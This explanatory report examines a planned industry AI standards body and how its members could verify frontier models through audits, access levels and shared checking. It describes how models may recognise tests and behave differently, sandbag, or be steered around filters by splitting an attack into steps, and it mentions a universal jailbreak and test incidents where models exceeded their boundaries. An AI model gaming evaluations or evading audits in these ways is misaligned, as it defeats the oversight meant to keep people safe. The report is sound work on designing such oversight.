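# Trust, shared verification and proprietary capture in AI safety standards bodies

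## What is an AI safety standards body, and who is trying to build one?

An AI safety standards body is an organisation that writes agreed requirements or test methods for AI systems, so that developers all use the same ones. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a paper on government testing institutes, uses a loose definition of standards from a UNESCO article, "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use". This report covers standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a handful of companies train. In 2026 three of those companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning a standards body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of December 2026, no reliable source confirms that it has opened.

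### Four jobs

People who argue about AI safety standards bodies often confuse four jobs that different organisations can do. The first is writing the standard, which might require developers to test every new model for its ability to help with a biological attack and specify the test method. The second is conformity assessment, which means checking whether a particular model or company meets the standard. The third is accreditation, in which an accreditation body checks that the assessors are competent and impartial. The fourth is enforcement, which means penalising failure, for example with a fine, expulsion from the scheme or exclusion from a market.

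A body that only writes standards can be small and cheap, but it leaves open who checks compliance. A body that also tests models needs computing power, scarce technical staff and access to unreleased systems, which are among its members' most valuable secrets. A body that can't enforce its standards depends on its members' goodwill, or on a government or customer that makes compliance a condition of doing business.

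Assessments also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own system. Most of what the public knows about new AI models comes from these assessments, which developers describe in published "system cards". The developer knows its system best but also has the most to gain from a pass. A second-party assessment is done by someone else with a stake in the result, typically a customer, such as a bank that inspects a supplier's model before buying it. A rival developer testing a competitor's model also counts as a second party. A third-party assessment is done by an organisation that neither makes nor buys the product, such as a government institute or METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. A third party can still depend on the developer for fees and access, so it is not necessarily independent.

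### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The plan for SAFA followed several months of improvised government action in Washington. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the day of the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the leaked draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and that it expressly ruled out any reading that created a mandatory licence. In June, however, the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*,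 2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". On 14 July he published his alternative, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis believes that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away. He therefore proposes a US standards body under federal oversight. He suggested modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers.

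The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes the essay at length. In outline, the body would set benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer released it openly. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the benchmarks would be exempt. The developer of a frontier-class model would share it with the body for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and, in systems that act on their own, for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. The body would revise its tests every quarter at first, and would eventually build secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the method had been shown to work, the review would become compulsory for any frontier model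 on the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs.

So the July proposal covered at least three of the four jobs outright. The body would write the tests, run them (with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was at stake) and eventually decide who could sell. The proposal partly covered the fourth by promising to encourage a field of third-party auditors. Industry would provide most of the funding. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority-independent board that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

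The idea was warmly received by the industry's standards. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella among the supporters. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea "thoughtful", and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a regular opponent of tech regulation, saw merit in it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, one that could block unsafe models, modelled on the US aviation regulator. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three chief executives had set out similar views in writing within five weeks.

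For a while, a federal standards body looked likely. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also oversees FINRA. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. By 28 August, Hess (2026) was also reporting in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had stopped.

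Accounts of why it stopped differ in emphasis. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the halt to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's Chinese-language summary of later reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, points to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may have backed away because the executives objected. 李 also reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. If that is right, the companies did not simply choose to go without a regulator.

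The talks became public in September. On the 12th Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Hassabis replied by pointing back to his July proposal. On the 15th OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of that proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On the 24th The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies would go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

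### What SAFA would do, and what nobody has settled

Nearly everything public about SAFA's design comes from that one report and its unnamed sources. Stan, who summarised the report four days later, noted that her publication had not independently verified it. OpenAI has confirmed on the record only that the talks were taking place and who was in them.

李 gives the fullest list of SAFA's functions. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also explain in practical terms how labs can carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, and set up a system of qualifications for outside auditors and audit firms. Of the four jobs, SAFA would therefore do a good deal of writing and a form of accreditation.

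The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to others, and some members wanted to add tests to those the US government already runs. Even less is known about enforcement. As Stan observes, nobody has set out what powers SAFA would have. Without federal backing, it could not keep a model off the market, the sanction that would eventually have enforced Hassabis's proposal. It could perhaps expel a member or publish failed test results, but no report describes such a rule.

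SAFA's membership is also unsettled. It would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, but its planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers of open models. The standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

The working group's list of possible leaders for the body included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that some people on the list had heard nothing formal. The two people mentioned for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits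 on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the government's testing centre. As in Christiano's case, the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them tend to have ties to the companies that build them, which will be a difficulty for any such body.

### Status in December 2026

One news aggregator reported in October that SAFA had formally launched, but no stronger source confirms this. As of December, it is still safest to describe SAFA as planned. The lack of a confirmed launch is not a sign of failure, since the reported target runs into early 2027.

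Meanwhile, the companies have made joint commitments elsewhere. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the six signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. On 4 December, executives from the same three companies, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, an initiative of King Charles III. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis was the best-known technologist behind them. He stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, and he says he will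 spend more time on policy.

### The bodies that already exist

SAFA would join several existing organizations in its field. The most similar is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practice and gives its members a place to exchange information, but it does not certify models. According to 李, the companies envision SAFA having more power than the Forum to get things done, and perhaps a direct role in testing.

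The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. It tests frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security but does not license them. Its position has been insecure. The draft order that Trump abandoned in May would have given classified testing to the National Security Agency, and Görgen describes a contest between the spy agencies and Commerce over who controls evaluation. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders told The Information that CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models, though their industry would run the alternative.

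The formal standards organisations are much older and work by committee. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission share a committee on AI, ISO/IEC SC 42. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own, JTC 21, which drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. These organisations write standards and leave certification to others. Some of their current work is similar to SAFA's. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), a notice for a talk by one of the editors, mentions a European standard on AI risk management and an international one on benchmarking language models and red teaming them (attacking them to find their weaknesses).

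*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison of international standards with the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, finds that the international standards are often abstract, that their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind and that updates come too slowly. It recommends combining the rigour of these standards with the frontier-specific content of the company frameworks. SAFA's reported task is to turn voluntary promises into common practice. This would supply part of that combination if SAFA had procedures for drafting and revision comparable to those used for international standards.

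### Why members want a joint scheme, and why outsiders distrust one

The most immediate attraction for companies is predictability. Anthropic's weeks of negotiation in June showed what a developer risks when no agreed test exists, and officials have less reason to freeze a model that has passed a recognised review. Cost matters too, as Hassabis wrote that large-scale testing would need substantial funding and computing. A lab that spends an extra month on safety tests, or slows its research, loses ground to any rival that does not, so even a cautious company has reason to want the same rule for everyone. Hassabis also expects testing to bring labs some prestige, because only frontier models would need it.

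Outsiders see the same arrangement as a way for the leading firms to write the terms of entry. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote, in a post quoted by The Straits Times, that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate". This worry is best founded for the benchmarks. An exemption for smaller developers saves them money, but whoever sets the threshold can move it, and an open-source project may be unable to manage a review that suits a company with thousands of staff. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and, ETV Bharat reports, would leave each company responsible for the safety of its own products. That would remove the danger of a cartel, but the public would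 have to rely on companies' assessments of their own products.

Other critics expect the body to be too soft. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" because of the conflicts of interest it creates. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was more sympathetic. Kahn quotes him as understanding the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but insisting on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory scheme. Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would take standard-setting away from the companies. In its blueprint, a federal regulator sets the standards, with industry practice as one input among several, and may never let them fall below a level already reached. SAFA could partly meet Bengio's objection through its own rules, but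 not ARI's, which concerns who has the authority to set standards.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said, in 李's account, that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem. Some developers would also stay outside any American scheme. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why foreign companies should submit to US approval, and finds only one motive in the July proposal, access to the American market. SAFA cannot offer or withhold that access because it has no government behind it. A state that built a powerful model for its own military would not need the market.

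## What does each member have to take on trust?

Suppose SAFA, or a body like it, publishes this statement: "Model M stayed below the agreed danger threshold on test T." M is a new frontier model, and T measures how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Rival labs use the statement to decide whether to keep following the shared rules, and a bank uses it to decide whether to buy M. Hardly any of these readers saw the test, and the assessors who ran it had to rely on what M's developer showed them.

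There is no settled way to classify what these people take on trust, so this report uses its own classification. It sorts trust by who relies on whom and what they rely on, and it draws on the audit literature, especially *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues.

Members rely on each other to submit their strongest models and not to skip the test, and on the body to set the threshold fairly and protect their secrets. The body relies on the assessor to run T properly and report the result, and the assessor relies on the developer to supply the right model and the relevant records. The public relies on all of them and is least able to check what they do.

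### Seven links behind one sentence

The sentence about M is properly supported only if seven separate things are true. If each were 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If one were false, that would not show that M is dangerous.

| Link | Who relies on whom | Who could err or deceive | Check that would replace trust | What the check costs | Trust that remains |
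|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: the tested model is the released M | Assessor on developer; members on each other | The developer supplies a tamer version or loosens the filters later | Compare the tested model with the released one, and repeat after changes | Deeper access to the model; constant monitoring | No stronger variant is in use elsewhere |
| Completeness: nothing the developer knows contradicts the result | Assessor on developer; members on each other | The developer withholds a bad internal result or a whole model | Sample the logs, interview staff, account for computing use | Staff time; exposure of trade secrets | Unsampled records resemble the sampled ones |
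| Validity: T measures the danger, and the threshold is in the right place | Members and public on body | The body picks a weak test, or M performs differently because it recognises T | Use a second method, retrain M to bring out hidden abilities, study its internals | More weeks and more computing | The result carries over to real use |
| Competence: the assessor ran T correctly | Body on assessor | The assessor misconfigures the test or misreads the output | A second team repeats part of the work; accreditation | Duplicate fees and computing | The two teams do not share a blind spot |
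| Impartiality: nobody bent the threshold or the verdict | Members and public on body and assessor | A member steers the threshold, or the assessor fears losing access or fees | Disclosure of interests; cooling-off periods between jobs | A smaller pool of experts | Nobody applies pressure off the record |
| Secrecy: T stayed hidden from the developer, and M's secrets stayed with the assessor | Developer and assessor on each other; members on body | The developer trains M on leaked questions, or an assessor takes designs to a rival | Secure rooms and devices; computing that hides each side's material | Slower work; specialist engineering | People do not pass on what they remember |
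| Honest reporting: the published sentence matches the finding | Public on everyone | The developer redacts too much, or the body overstates the result | An overseer reads the full report; the assessor discloses redactions | One more party sees confidential material | The overseer would speak up |

### The model and the records

The identity link, between the model tested and the model released, has already failed in practice. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past them. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the launch version, but AISI could not properly test that version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the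 public was left with OpenAI's word. An assessor can narrow this gap by building a statistical signature of the tested model's behaviour and comparing it with the product customers use.

Completeness is harder to check because the assessor does not know what is missing. M's developer might have run T itself, with better tools, and got a worse score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which METR addressed this by obtaining a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful because a company takes a risk by lying in writing, but the assessor still has to believe it. A stronger check is compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips were used for. If the declared projects do not account for all the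 compute used, the developer may have trained a model that it never mentioned.

### When a model recognises the test

Test results can mislead even when the developer is honest, because frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability, explains why this can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

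The size of the effect is disputed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. This is a correlation, and the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in an evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

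Experiments that change a model's awareness directly are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. Neither result settles the matter, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting its remarks gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one.

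An alignment assessment is a judgement on whether a model follows its developers' intentions. At least one assessor declined to issue one because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a less drastic response, an audit protocol called TRACE that produces a restricted claim instead of a score.

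These findings bear on M only indirectly, because they mostly concern how a model tends to behave, whereas T measures what M can do. The corresponding worry for T is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. An assessor who can only send prompts and read answers has little chance of telling a model that can't break into a network from one that can but is sandbagging. Retraining the model on relevant examples or examining its internal activity gives the assessor a better chance, but both require access that developers are reluctant to grant.

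### One version, one setting

Even a valid result for "M" may not apply to every version or use of it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the scope of each finding: the version, its tools and data, the people using it, the permitted uses, and whatever the assessor left out. A new version would need a fresh review, and so would a new setting, because the same model may pose little risk when it drafts emails and a serious one when it screens job applicants.

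Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. In M's case, the assessor might test the public product while the developer's own staff use a stronger variant with wider permissions (portfolio blindness). The developer might add a web browser or relax a filter after the test (configuration drift). M might refuse to plan an attack in a chat window, yet help when other software splits the attack into innocent-looking steps (safe components, unsafe assembly). Or the developer might guard M's public interface well but protect its weights badly (boundary mismatch). A thief who copied the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, could run M without any safeguards.

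The people who run these tests acknowledge their limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that assessments become less reliable as they move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together.

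More testing time helps, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may keep changing the model during a long review, so that the version the assessor has studied most carefully is no longer the one that goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding, with software monitoring for changes between assessments. The sentence about M would then be less useful in advertising, because it would carry an expiry condition and read something like "Version 3 of M, with the tools and filters in place on 1 March, stayed below the threshold on T".

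### From access to assurance

How much trust an audit can replace depends largely on what the assessor is allowed to see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. Black-box access lets the assessor send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and lets the assessor retrain the model on chosen data. White-box access gives the assessor full access to the internals.

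They define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these depths with the amount of information the developer discloses. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. The time evaluators get varies separately. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems.

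Access levels describe what an assessor receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much an outsider may conclude from the assessment.

**AAL-1, limited assurance.** The assessor works for a few weeks or months with black-box access to several versions of one system. It can switch safety filters off, reads a limited set of internal documents, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. An outsider could conclude that a short examination found no sign of M crossing the threshold. The audit would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and it could not detect deliberate concealment.

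An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** assessment takes months or longer. The assessor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and interviews with staff in several departments. It repeats some of the developer's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one on sale. These checks are enough to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. An outsider could conclude that the developer's scores on T were real and that M was released under the stated procedure. The assessor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving it.

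At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for several years, with white-box access to all models and the authority to examine any decision. Continuous monitoring should reveal most concealment, including large undeclared training runs, so an outsider could conclude that the developer was not hiding a larger version of M. The outsider must still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

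**AAL-4, very high assurance.** Verification is continuous, and the auditors assume that a well-funded company will cheat if it can. They use surprise inspections, several independent teams, and hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it ran. The model for this level is arms control. The sentence about M would hold even if the developer had tried to falsify it, barring unknown methods of evasion or flaws in the cryptography.

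Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be candidates to do the audits. The levels describe an audit's effort and access but don't give the probability that a finding is wrong.

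For a body made up of competitors, the important boundary lies between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The levels within reach, up to AAL-2, assume that a company is not lying, which its rivals may doubt. Even AAL-3, by the paper's account, would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. In its first years, then, SAFA could show its members that the others were not careless, but it could not rule out cheating.

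### The access assessors actually get

Access improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. In exchange, the companies could approve which of this evidence was made public, according to METR's summary of the project.

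The next step was the embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research each tried this with one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. A reader of the summary therefore could not judge the honest-reporting link.

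In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised embedded assessors employee-level access and the freedom to publish their findings. In talks over the details, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether major redactions had been made.

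OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. On paper the access is substantial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. The individual agreements are narrower:

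- Apollo has a team of six for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms: OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that it may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
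- METR is working to a scope that OpenAI itself, in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, called "less expansive" than METR's own proposal.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

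Access to staff is especially important because employees often know which records are missing. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two men will be slower to volunteer information, so an assessor could interview many employees and still have weak evidence that the records are complete.

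### Does deeper access create new dangers?

Developers reasonably object that each additional assessor could leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with grey-box access can use the model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. An assessor who learns how the safety filters fail has information that an attacker would want. One who works for several labs may also accidentally pass know-how between them.

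Testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had reported incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, some of which are deliberately run with lowered safeguards. The test set-ups and controls had allowed models to act beyond the intended boundaries. Confidentiality agreements don't protect third parties from this danger.

But much of the leak risk is manageable. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the assessor run experiments through a controlled interface, with temporary accounts and a log of every action. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working on site can provide deeper access under stronger security. Other tools protect the assessor's secrets from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation with a confidential biosecurity benchmark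 in which the secure computation took just over a minute. In a related post, Google DeepMind staff wrote that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technology is still young. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar trial by Anthropic and AISI that had covered only small, non-production systems.

The objection therefore supports some restrictions much better than others. Requiring a laptop to stay in the building protects secrets without changing what the assessor learns, whereas letting the company choose which employees may talk, or redact the evidence behind a conclusion, protects them by weakening the finding. Protecting secrets can't always be separated from limiting the assessment because, as one of Reuters' sources said, what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues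 would have an oversight body receive the unredacted report at AAL-3 and inspect the audit itself. The developer would then have to trust one more organisation with its secrets, and its rivals would have to trust that organisation's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

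## How can members divide the work of checking?

Each assessor who gets deep access to a model adds to the cost and to the risk that secrets leak. Members of a standards body therefore want to avoid having the same model checked repeatedly. But if only one assessor looks at a model, nobody else will catch what that assessor misses.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Five developers each release one frontier model a year, and assessing one model costs $2 million. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit of moderate depth at $1 million or more, so that amount is plausible, but the comparison has the same result at any price.

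### Four arrangements and their cost

Under pairwise checking, every member assesses every other member's model. Each of n members does n − 1 assessments, so the group does n(n − 1). That is 20 assessments and $40 million a year for five members, and 90 assessments and $180 million a year for ten.

Under rotation, each member assesses one rival a year, and the assignments change annually. With a pooled team, the members jointly pay for one group of assessors who examine everyone. With accredited outsiders, an independent firm approved by an accreditation body assesses each model, and all the members accept its result. Each of these arrangements requires only n assessments, one per model. In the example, that means five assessments costing $10 million in total.

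| Arrangement | Assessments a year (five members) | Cost | Outside teams that see each model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise checking | 20 | $40 million | 4, all rivals | Cost and exposure grow with the square of the membership |
| Rotation among rivals | 5 | $10 million | 1 rival | Quality depends on which rival draws the job |
| One pooled team | 5 | $10 million | 1 shared team | One blind spot affects every model |
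| Accredited outsiders | 5 | $10 million plus accreditation | 1 independent firm | Members rely on the weakest firm they accept |

The table leaves out the work of the developer's engineers, who have to set up access and answer questions for each visiting team. Under pairwise checking, they would do this four times for every model.

### What a single check misses

Suppose a model crosses the danger threshold, and each team that checks it has a 20% chance of missing this. If two teams check the model and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With three teams the chance that all miss it falls to 0.8%, and with four to 0.16%.

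Pairwise checking is by far the safest arrangement on paper, but most of the benefit comes from the second assessment. Giving every model a second assessment costs the group another $10 million and cuts the miss rate by 16 percentage points. A third costs the same again but cuts the rate by only 3.2 points, and a fourth cuts it by 0.64.

These figures also assume that the teams' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. If all the teams use the same benchmark and the model recognises it, they will all get the same misleading result. If the developer has left a damaging record out of the files it shows to assessors, no team will find it there. Let m be the chance that one check misses the fault and ρ the correlation between the two teams' misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. The chance that both miss is then

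m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 12%, three times the figure for unrelated errors. When ρ is 1, it is 20%, so the second assessment adds nothing. A body that pays for a second check should therefore choose people with different tools and, if possible, a different kind of access.

Rotation and a pooled team cost the same, but they also differ in how correlated their misses are. Suppose all five models have the same fault, and each examination has a 20% chance of missing it. If five separate teams each examine one model and their errors are unrelated, the chance that they all miss the fault is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one team examines all five and its misses come from a gap in its methods, the chance is 20%, although the expected number of missed faults is the same. Separate teams may therefore be preferable for a danger that could spread from any of the models, because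 at least one team would probably find the fault and report it. A pooled team is better for comparing models because it applies the same method to each.

Extra checks produce more false alarms, even if the budget is unlimited. If each team wrongly fails 5% of safe models and the teams' errors are independent, four checks will produce at least one false alarm for 18.5% of safe models. The body would need a rule for conflicting verdicts, and letting any one assessor block a release would give each rival a veto.

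### Random repeats and deterrence

A cheaper option, at $12 million in total, is to assess each model once and then repeat one of the five assessments, chosen at random. This does little to catch honest mistakes. The overall miss rate falls only from 20% to 16.8%, because four of the five models still get a single check. It is mainly useful for deterring cheating, since no member knows in advance whose assessment the body will repeat.

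Take a developer that could fool the first assessor, for instance by submitting a tamer version of its model. Call its gain from doing so G, the chance of a repeat p, the chance that a repeat detects the cheating d, and the penalty on discovery F. On average the developer gains G and loses p × d × F. If it cares only about the expected outcome, cheating stops paying when

p × d × F > G.

Suppose cheating is worth $50 million to the developer because it can release its model several weeks earlier. With a 20% chance of a repeat and an 80% chance that the repeat detects the cheating, p × d is 0.16, so the penalty must exceed $312.5 million, or 6.25 times the gain. The 80% is probably too high, because it is the figure for ordinary faults and a cheat will try to hide. If a repeat detects deliberate cheating only 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed $625 million.

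A voluntary body may not have a penalty that severe. No report describes SAFA as able to fine anyone, so its penalty might be expulsion and bad publicity. If those cost a developer $100 million, the chance of a repeat assessment must exceed 62.5% to deter it, which raises the annual bill to about $16.3 million. If they cost less than $62.5 million, even repeating every assessment would not deter the developer, because 80% of the penalty would still be less than the gain. The body would then need stronger sanctions or better detection.

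Very large penalties can harm honest members. If 5% of repeats on honest members led to false accusations, a $312.5 million penalty would give each honest member an expected loss of about $3.1 million a year, more than its $2.4 million share of the $12 million bill. The penalty would also deter less, because members could be penalized even if they were honest, so deterrence would require about $333 million. It would be fairer to reserve the heavy penalty for evidence of concealment, such as a substituted model, and to treat a difference in scores alone as a reason for further testing.

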